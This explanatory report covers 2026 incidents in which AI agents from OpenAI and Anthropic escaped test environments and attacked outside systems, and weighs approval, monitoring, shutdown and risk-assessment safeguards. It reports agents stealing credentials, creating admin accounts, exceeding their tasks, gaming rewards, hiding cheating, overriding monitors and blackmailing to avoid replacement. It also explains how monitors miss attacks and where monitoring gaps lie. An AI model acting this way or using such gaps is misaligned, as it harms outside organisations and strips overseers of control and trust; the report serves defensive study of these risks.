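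Current models still fail at some attacks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model's ability to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, about two to four times the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top "Elite" class. Irregular published these results before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra.

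## Approval, monitoring and recovery

Nobody was monitoring the Zero Energy network when OpenAI's models broke into it. On a monitored platform, an operator can refuse an action that the permissions allow, or stop an agent partway and repair some of the damage. The table compares six ways of doing this.

| Measure | When it acts | Effect on leaks | Effect on unauthorised changes |
|---|---|---|---|
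| Approval by a person | Before the action | Can prevent them | Can prevent them |
| Live blocking by a monitor | Before the action | Can prevent them | Can prevent them |
| Review after the fact | After the action | Shows what has gone | Shows what needs repair |
| Shutdown | Usually after the first harm | Stops the agent leaking more | Stops the agent changing more |
| Replacing credentials | After a theft, ideally before the thief uses them | Makes a leaked credential useless, but not other leaked data | Ends changes that rely on stolen access |
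| Restoring from backups | After the harm | None | Reverses them if a good copy survives |

Only the first two can prevent a leak. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic likewise distinguishes blocking from later monitoring, and irreversible threats from reversible ones.

### Approval before consequential actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, an action that needed a person's approval. Anthropic reports that this and the other cases it described had minimal real-world impact. But the sender may not be able to withdraw a form once it is submitted, so such a mistake is best caught just before submission.

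Approval worked in the UK AI Security Institute's test, where a human maintainer refused the malicious code Mythos 5 proposed. The institute also reports that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it only inside an isolated environment. Both people had reason to distrust a stranger's code and could inspect it. An employee who sees only an agent's own description of its request is less able to spot a harmful one. The harness can help by showing the recipient, the files and the exact command, taken from the tool call rather than the model's summary.

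People cannot approve everything an agent does, so operators have to choose which actions should wait for approval. Good candidates are actions that are hard to reverse or that widen the agent's access, such as sending files outside the company, deleting backups and changing permissions.

A second model can do part of the selection. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has an optional mode in which another model reviews tool calls that need extra permissions and either blocks the risky ones or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI ran this reviewer on records of the Hugging Face attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

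### Blocking an action before it runs

A live monitor checks a tool call before the harness carries it out. Anthropic tested several of its monitors on the records of its three main incidents to see which would have caught them. These included the checker in Claude Code's auto mode, which can deny individual actions, and an offline monitor, which reviews records after the event.

| Model in the incident | Actions that auto mode would have denied | Actions that the offline monitor flagged |
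|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% | About 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% | About 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Only points where the model wrote about the harm |

When auto mode denies an action, the agent receives the reason and keeps running, so it can try again. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up the attack after a denial and went back to gathering information. Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was denied again. Anthropic believes auto mode would have broadly stopped Mythos 5, because its new attempts were fairly simple, but did not run enough tests to learn how often the model might have succeeded. After three denials in a row, auto mode also prompts the user to decide whether to continue.

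Auto mode mostly failed to stop the internal research model. That model's record looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, and Anthropic had instructed the checker to allow the intended parts of such exercises. The model rarely tried to continue after a denial, but it received few denials.

The filters on Anthropic's public models did better. Those for Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each stopped all three records within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described a hacking exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, each filter still flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in every record, and one flag is enough to end a session. But filters this sensitive would also halt a legitimate hacking test, so Anthropic does not use them in such tests.

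In August Anthropic introduced a monitor for its own tests that looks for attempts to probe or leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic says the monitor reliably catches the behaviour seen in the incidents, but gives no detection rate. Anthropic knew what those incidents looked like when it built the monitor, so the result is weaker evidence about how well it would catch unfamiliar attacks.

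### Review after the fact

Until the summer, Anthropic watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can estimate fairly well how often common faults occur, but is a poor way to find a rare one. If a company reviews one run in 20, it has a 95 per cent chance of missing a single bad run. Anthropic has since extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents.

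The offline monitor in the table is a copy of Claude Opus 4.8 instructed to look for sabotage and unusually reckless behaviour, followed by a second filter. It reads the model's written reasoning as well as its actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated its attack as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left the instructions, tool calls and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1 per cent to about 50 per cent.

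Removing the reasoning would not work in every case. The monitor caught the internal research model only because that model noticed the harm it had done and wrote about it in its reasoning. An operator could check each record with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either check raised an alarm. This would take more work and produce more false alarms.

Monitoring a model's reasoning also depends on the model continuing to write down what matters. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

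An alternative is to inspect the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. Anthropic has tools that translate some of this activity into words and already runs monitors based on them in its live services. But in December 2026, Lindsey wrote that such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

### Ten harmful actions in ten million

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 10 million actions, of which 10 are harmful. The monitor detects 99 per cent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. The expected numbers are:

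true alarms = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 9,999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000

About one alarm in a thousand is real. At five minutes per alarm, a person would need more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks, to check them all.

A better detection rate would hardly help, because even perfect detection would add only 0.1 true alarms on average. Reducing false alarms would help far more. If the monitor wrongly flagged 0.001 per cent of harmless actions, it would raise 100 false alarms, and about one alarm in 11 would be real.

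*Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that asks Claude to assess each conversation right after it has replied. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, the monitor caught 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger monitor had marked as potentially harmful, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones. At that false-alarm rate, 10 million harmless conversations would produce 100,000 false alarms. Anthropic designed the method to find people who misuse Claude. It would be a poor safeguard against a hostile model, because the model would be assessing itself.

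Anthropic faced the same problem in practice when it searched for earlier incidents. Its first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts, of which only seven, or about one in 1.3 million, were runs that made up the four incidents.

A second monitor can remove most false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. In the example, a second monitor with the same accuracy would leave about 9.8 true alarms and 10 false ones. But two monitors that read the same misleading explanation may both accept it, in which case the second adds little.

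How much disruption a false alarm causes also depends on what it triggers. If the monitor only blocks the action, the company loses one harmless action in a thousand, and the agent can often finish its work another way. But if every alarm wakes an engineer, the same monitor is unusable. An operator can therefore make live blocking more sensitive than the alerts that go to people.

OpenAI is adding decoys where an intruder might find them, and touching one sets off an alarm. An agent doing ordinary work has little reason to touch a decoy, so these alarms are rare and each deserves immediate attention.

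Most of the attacks in 2026 took many steps, which also makes them easier to catch. A monitor with a 7 per cent chance of catching each action, independently of the others, has about a 97 per cent chance of catching at least one of 50. The monitor has only one chance to catch a hostile agent that leaks a document in a single permitted email.

### How long detection took

An alarm doesn't help if the person who receives it lets the activity continue. Anthropic's automated monitors flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the exercises stayed in use longer than they should have. OpenAI's staff also let the hacking test continue after the June alert.

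| Case | When the behaviour began | First alert | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| First takeover of OpenAI's package service | June 26 | June 27 | Staff let the test continue, then took the service offline on July 5 |
| OpenAI agents' renewed internet access and attack on Hugging Face | July 8 | July 19, from later activity inside OpenAI | Staff began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert |
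| UK AISI's test | July 25 | July 28 | Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert |

Anthropic found the earliest of its own four incidents about seven months after it happened.

UK AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine, and the staff who ran the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They stopped all the runs, isolated the machines and disabled internal access to the most capable models. By then, the agents had been acting against outsiders for about three days. The alert came from general security monitoring. UK AISI says that dedicated real-time monitoring of the test could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner, and it is now adding this.

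OpenAI responded more slowly on July 19. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, but staff did not begin to stop the tests until 17:37. In that time, the agents read the 956 stored secrets (14:43) and took control of an underlying server (by 15:59), and one of them created a new administrator account (16:48). The secrets included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. An operator should keep such credentials, and the monitor's records, where the monitored agents cannot reach them.

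OpenAI has since set stricter targets. Its monitors check models' reasoning and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. Someone is on duty at all hours to receive the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described this as an automatic pause. But according to OpenAI, the pause is left to staff, and the company is still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

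The new rule would have made a difference on July 19. Staff would have had to clear the alert or pause the agents by 13:03, even allowing half an hour each for the notification and the decision. That was an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets.

OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI is judging with hindsight, and a hostile model might write less openly. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that serious preventive controls "still seem to be missing".

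Half an hour is also too long for some kinds of harm. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's live database in nine seconds. For such actions, an operator needs to require approval, block them in real time, or set a delay before the deletion takes effect.

Limits on outgoing traffic give people more time to respond to a leak. If a platform can send out at most 1 megabit per second and staff stop an agent after an hour, the agent can have leaked no more than 450 megabytes, or about 450,000 of the ten million customer records in the earlier example.

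### Shutting a model down

A shutdown prevents further leaks and changes by the agents it reaches. It should work from outside the agent, for instance by ending its programs and cutting its network connection, because a hostile agent might ignore a request to stop.

The operator also has to know where every copy is running. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of research models behind the attack had stopped. On July 29, the company found and shut down another version from that family, which had been handling little traffic.

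The agents' programs and accounts remained after OpenAI stopped its tests. In the first hours of July 20, staff ended six sets of programs that agents had started, removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. Shutting down only OpenAI's own systems would also have left programs running on other companies' machines.

OpenAI then stopped all training and use of the main research model and models derived from it. It moved the weights of these models into restricted storage, deleted the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys. These steps kept the evidence while making the models harder to run. OpenAI is also developing a tool that lets staff halt tests across the company by type of agent or task, which should make the next shutdown faster.

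A shutdown is expensive for a business that relies on its agents, so the person on duty may hesitate. The decision is easier if the company has agreed beforehand who may stop the agents and how essential work will continue, perhaps with staff or an older model. OpenAI is writing rules on who can make such decisions, after an incident in which different teams were responsible for alignment, safety and security.

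### Replacing credentials

After a break-in, staff have to assume that the agent copied every credential it could read. Replacing those credentials, as Hugging Face had done before OpenAI contacted it, prevents further use of the copies, which protects against both data leaks and changes to systems.

An attacker can use some credentials to create others. On July 13, OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign its access tokens. On July 19, agents used material left over from that theft to regain administrator rights. Staff had to revoke the signing key as well as delete the agents' accounts, because the agents could otherwise have made more accounts.

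Staff should stop the agent and isolate the affected machines before replacing stolen credentials, then issue the replacements from a machine the agent never reached. If the agent still controls a machine that receives the new credentials, it can read them. When the stolen credentials belong to another organisation, the operator can only warn the owner, so those credentials stay usable for longer if the theft is discovered late.

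### Restoring from backups

A backup can reverse an unauthorised change if the agent could not also alter the backup. PocketOS got its recent data back only from copies that its hosting company kept at another site. An operator should keep at least one set of backups that no agent's credentials can delete.

Staff also have to know when the damage began, because a later backup may contain it. OpenAI's alert on July 19 came 11 days after its agents had regained internet access. With a delay that long, a company that kept daily backups for only a week would have no clean copy of a file that an agent altered on the first day. The operator should therefore keep some backups for much longer than detecting a change is likely to take.

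Restoring a system also restores any flaw that staff have not found. For example, agents escaped again through OpenAI's rebuilt package service. After the July 19 alert, OpenAI began rebuilding the entire compromised cluster, including its database and storage.

Developers can also restore an earlier version of a model. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed the model writing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had never mentioned one, along with other signs that it was learning to game its rewards. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the exercises and resumed from a copy saved before the behaviour appeared. With a hostile model, the developer would have to find a copy saved before the model became hostile, and the model might have behaved well for a long time afterwards.

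## How developers and outside reviewers judge the risk

No test can yet show whether a model is hostile, so a developer that relies on a model has to use indirect evidence to argue that it would do little harm. *Landmark new METR report*, a podcast episode from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, sorts that evidence into motive, opportunity and means. Motive is whether the model would try to do harm. Opportunity depends on the model's access and on how closely people and monitors watch it. Means are the skills it would need, such as planning over several days or hiding its tracks.

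The argument that a model has no motive to do harm gives no protection if the developer has misjudged the model's character. The argument that it has no opportunity rests on containment and can hold even if the model is hostile. The argument that it lacks the skill can also hold for a hostile model, but only until a more skilful model replaces it. A model may also hide its skill by deliberately performing badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

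### METR's assessment of four companies

In its first Frontier Risk Report, released in May 2026, METR examined whether AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it had access to the four companies' most capable internal models and to unpublished information about how the companies used them.

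METR assessed agents' capabilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish the work or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

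To test what opportunities a hostile Claude would have, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of one. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the plan almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Anthropic's monitors do read a model's written reasoning, which is the equivalent of those notes. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to do what the researcher did. That conclusion holds only while models have to write out their plans, and Anthropic's newer models can do more without writing.

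METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about two months later. The case does not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment, because OpenAI had started the agents itself. OpenAI's staff eventually shut them down, but this only weakly supports METR's view that a company could stop a rogue deployment, because the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

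### Anthropic's case in February 2026

Anthropic has published unusually detailed arguments about the risk from its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues rated the risk from the company's summer 2025 models as very low but not fully negligible. In an outside review, METR (2025) agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low, but objected that Claude Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that the tests would not reveal.

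In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", this time mainly for Claude Opus 4.6. The rating covers only sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely, such as tampering with safety research. It does not cover other harms, such as a model stealing a customer's files or deleting a company's database.

Anthropic's main claims included two about the character of Opus 4.6 and two about its abilities. The company said that its usual training was unlikely to produce dangerous hidden goals and that its tests had found none. It also said that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests, and that the model could not carry out a complex plan without reasoning in writing, where monitors could see it.

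In one test of ability, Anthropic told Opus 4.6 to complete a secret side task while appearing to do only its main one. The model succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts when a monitor could read its reasoning. If attempts are independent, the chance of five successes in a row is:

0.18⁵ ≈ 0.0002

That is about one in 5,300, which supports Anthropic's argument about plans that need many hidden steps. The result is much less reassuring for leaks that take a single step, since nearly one in five would go undetected. Anthropic did not consider the test strong evidence, partly because it had no human results for comparison.

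Anthropic also tested whether it could identify malicious models. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones. However, the researchers had not trained the three models to hide their sabotage, and had built them from an older model than Opus 4.6.

Anthropic then considered eight pathways to catastrophe and graded how much each safeguard contributed. The table shows its grades for the model's character, which it calls lack of propensity, and for monitoring and related safeguards.

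| Pathway | Reliance on character | Reliance on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | Strong | Weak |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Moderate | Moderate |
| Hiding flaws in code for later models to use | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training data of later models | Strong | Moderate |
| Copying model weights out and running them elsewhere | Moderate | Moderate |
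| Running unmonitored inside Anthropic for a long time | Moderate | Weak |
| Sabotaging research at other AI developers | Moderate | Moderate |
| Manipulating decisions in major governments | Strong | Weak |

If the model is hostile, the middle column offers no protection. Monitoring is not graded "strong" for any pathway, and it is weak for three. Anthropic had other safeguards, such as ordinary network security against hidden flaws in code. For stolen weights, it also relied on the model's limits, since an escaped copy would have to pay for or steal computing power and keep itself running. It thought catching a model trying to escape might reduce risk more than a successful escape would increase it. That view is reasonable for a clumsy model but becomes less convincing as models get better at working alone.

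The company disclosed gaps in its monitoring. Its automatic review of Claude Code covered at least 10 per cent of most internal users' prompts, and some internal uses had no automatic monitor. The company had not tested the monitoring process from start to finish. It had no monitoring aimed at sabotage in customers' use of its models and depended on voluntary reports from users and researchers.

### Why the rating moved from very low to low

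In its spring assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the risk very low but higher than for earlier models. It had found that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions of the model had actively concealed such actions.

In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic cited the recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic had not estimated that any particular pathway was now more dangerous. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, the company believed its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain of them.

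The August report divides the risk into three parts: faults that Anthropic already knows about, unknown faults that would appear in many situations, and unknown faults that would appear only in particular ones. It breaks each part down in the same way:

expected harm = chance of the fault × harm it would cause × share of that harm not prevented

A developer can rate the risk as "low" because it thinks its model is unlikely to be hostile, even if its containment would let through a good deal of harm. For example, if a developer thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that its model is hostile and expects its safeguards to prevent 90 per cent of the harm, the expected harm is 0.01 × 0.1, or a thousandth of what an unrestrained hostile model would do. If the model turns out to be hostile, the expected harm is a tenth, which is 100 times as much.

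The factors also share a weakness because they rely on the same claim. That claim, the first Anthropic made in August, is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic uses it to argue both that hidden faults are rare and that staff would catch their effects. It accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false.

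thezvi also sets out how far monitoring inside Anthropic had grown. One monitor read all the output that came with written reasoning from most internal users' most common agent software. Another read a quarter of the exchanges in which common coding agents might take an important action. People then examined about 50 suspicious records a week. A filtering stage cut false alarms about 185-fold, but in two sets of tests it also threw out most of the real ones.

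Some agent activity still had no monitoring, and Anthropic admitted that a model with a good understanding of its situation could in principle predict where the gaps were. There were also simple ways to switch the monitoring off. When Anthropic asked its models to guess the system's most important weaknesses, they did not name these. That is fair evidence that an honest model doesn't know them, but a hostile model that did know them would have good reason to hide it.

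A developer can also be wrong about its own safeguards. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million contractor chats over eleven months (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). It then changed the rating it had given itself in February for chemical and biological weapons. Two of the four risks it rates moved up in August, though neither rose above "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*).

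METR, an outside reviewer, did not think that Anthropic had adequately supported its February conclusion about AI that automates research, according to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. A trust that helps oversee Anthropic had the power to request an external review for the August report but had not done so. The risk ratings have no numerical definitions, so two reviewers could agree on all the evidence and still choose different ratings.

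### Judgements by OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's published ratings, such as the "Critical" cyber rating for GPT-6 Astra, mainly measure what a model can do if it tries. The company assesses motive through alignment tests before release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in these tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

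A failed alignment test can stop a release, but a pass is less informative. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not detected misalignment as severe as Mythos 5 later showed. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that contained signs of both simulation and reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope.

In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind assessed the risk from models' abilities alone. They tested whether models could reason about getting around oversight, and whether they understood their own situation well enough to exploit it. The researchers argued that a model that failed at both could hardly cause severe harm by secretly working against its developer, and no model at the time showed a worrying level of either skill. METR's finding that agents were still poor at stealth in early 2026 supports the same argument for newer models, including Google's.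 But developers have to repeat such tests for every new model, and a model that recognises the tests could fail them on purpose.

### Experiments on motive

In 2025, Anthropic ran simulations in which models leaked plans to a competitor. It placed 16 models from several developers in invented companies, gave them access to email, and then threatened to replace the model or changed the company's plans to conflict with the model's assigned goal. In a version that tested for blackmail, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed someone in 55 per cent of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it stated that the situation was a test.

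That difference makes it hard to trust a good result from a model that suspects a test. The problem has grown since. OpenAI found that its o3 model and later ones reasoned more about their situation as training to improve their capabilities continued. It also says that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results. Bad results from invented scenarios are hard to interpret too, because researchers design the scenarios to make harm tempting. Later simulations by Lynch and colleagues again produced leaks and covert code changes, but METR gave little weight to such evidence in its Frontier Risk Report.

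An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 is more informative because it changed a model's training and measured the effect. In the spring, the company had found faults in more than 10 per cent of the exercises it was using to train models. Some were impossible or broken, and others let a model earn its reward by cheating. To see what effect such faults might have, researchers trained an early version of Opus 4.8 on 80 real exercises where models had cheated or reviewers had found that they could cheat.

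Researchers then put the model in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, in which a second model made up the results of its tool calls. In these simulations, the model being tested broke out of its sandbox and attacked both internal and outside systems. It was also willing to tamper with the software that calculated its reward, to give advice on making bioweapons if that would satisfy a grader, and to try repeatedly to get around safety monitoring. The same model before the extra training and several of Anthropic's public models all behaved less badly.

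Because the starting model was the same, the comparison is good evidence that rewards for cheating can cause an agent to attack. It is weaker evidence about why Mythos 5 or OpenAI's models attacked, since Anthropic had deliberately gathered faulty exercises. Anthropic says only that such faults probably contributed to its own incidents.

The trained model still looked fairly well behaved on tasks with no score or grader, thezvi reports. It cheated significantly less when Anthropic described one exercise as a test for cheating, and often reasoned that passing the test meant holding back. When Anthropic said that it would check for cheating, the model often tried to hide the cheating or override the monitor. A model like this counts as hostile even though it acts only to get a high score, and an ordinary alignment test might not detect it.

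A model's behaviour may not reveal its ultimate aim. OpenAI says a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or to serve another aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. During training, several leading models have, without any special prompt, reasoned about what a grader would reward. OpenAI considers this evidence of reward-seeking but a poor way to measure it, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without writing them down.

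### What the 2026 incidents imply

Some reviewers see the summer's incidents as a large step towards a loss of human control. thezvi is inclined to rate Anthropic's risk as "medium" and argues that its eight pathways depend too much on deliberate malice. Much of the harm at OpenAI, including damage to the company's training process, was a side effect of agents trying to pass a test. He also expects some dangerous behaviour to appear suddenly, because a capable model may not attempt something until it is likely to succeed.

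The incidents support the first of these arguments well. OpenAI's agents broke into another company with no known goal beyond passing the test and helping each other pass it, so defenders cannot wait for proof of a larger motive. The idea of a sudden change has less direct support. OpenAI's agents had misused the package service for weeks before the attack, which was an early warning sign, but a model waiting for a better chance would not have given one.

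Critics also doubt that the companies would notice such behaviour themselves. In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office pointed out that the company began reviewing its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The earliest incident known at that point had gone undetected for about three months. The office saw no sign that Anthropic's own systems would have caught the incidents. This criticism applies most strongly to outside tests, where monitoring was a known gap, and less to agents doing internal coding work, which Anthropic watched more closely. But it undermines the argument that harmful models must be rare because nobody has seen one.

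Anthropic's own position is in between. After its fuller investigation, the company said it had found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight, and it did not regard the behaviour as a new kind of misalignment. But the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults could be. In February it had listed events that would cast doubt on its case, including an unexpected and egregious act by a model that had already passed an alignment audit. Mythos 5's attempt to plant malicious code during the UK institute's test comes close to such an event, although an attack on an outside software project does not clearly fit any of the eight pathways.

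A sceptic can explain much of what happened without any hostile motive, as models pursuing the goal they had been given under poor instructions. Anthropic's reruns support this explanation much more strongly for Opus 4.7 than for Mythos 5. It does not fit the OpenAI agents that wrote that they were exceeding their task.

Sceptics may also suspect that the companies benefit from making their models sound dangerous. Anthropic cites the incidents to argue for coordinated limits on the pace of AI development across the industry, and such limits could protect a company that is already ahead. That is a reason to be careful with Anthropic's interpretation, but the evidence that the incidents happened does not depend on the developers' word. Hugging Face recorded the intrusion before it knew whose models were responsible, and the UK institute detected and reported the actions in its own test.

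Commercial interest can also lead a company to play down a problem. Anthropic first described its incidents as mainly operational failures, a more comfortable explanation than the one it reached in September. Outside investigators can correct for both kinds of bias if they see the full records and can publish without the company's approval. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack only partly met those conditions.
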